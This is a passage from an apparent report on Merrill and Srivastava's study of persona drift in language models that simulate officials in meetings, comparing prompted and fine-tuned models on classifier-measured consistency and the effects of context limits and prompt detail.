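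The average size of the drift, whether up or down, was 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for trained ones. Training reduced it in 12 of 18 comparisons. The trained models often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, possibly because their training examples also included earlier dialogue. On a second measure, which scored only whether an utterance could plausibly have come from the official, training did not consistently reduce drift.

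The study also suggests that fading attention doesn't fully explain drift. The software kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of each meeting, so a very long history never drew attention away from the persona. Even so, when one prompted model played the appeal court, the classifier's accuracy fell by 38 points in one version of the test and 45 in another. Some of the drop could have happened while the history was still filling up. Because of the same limit, the study can't show whether a trained persona would last through tens of thousands of tokens.

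The trained models were more stable, but they still weren't close copies of the officials. In the main results, the classifier matched 20% to 33% of their utterances to the right official, compared with 11% to 20% for prompted models. The trained models also still did better with a prompt. In a separate comparison, they passed as the official in 64% of utterances with the full system prompt and 34% with none. The rate rose to 89% when the researchers cut only a list of statistics about how the official spoke from the full prompt. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that too much detail may conflict with what the model learned in training, so a maker who has trained a character may do best with a short description of it.
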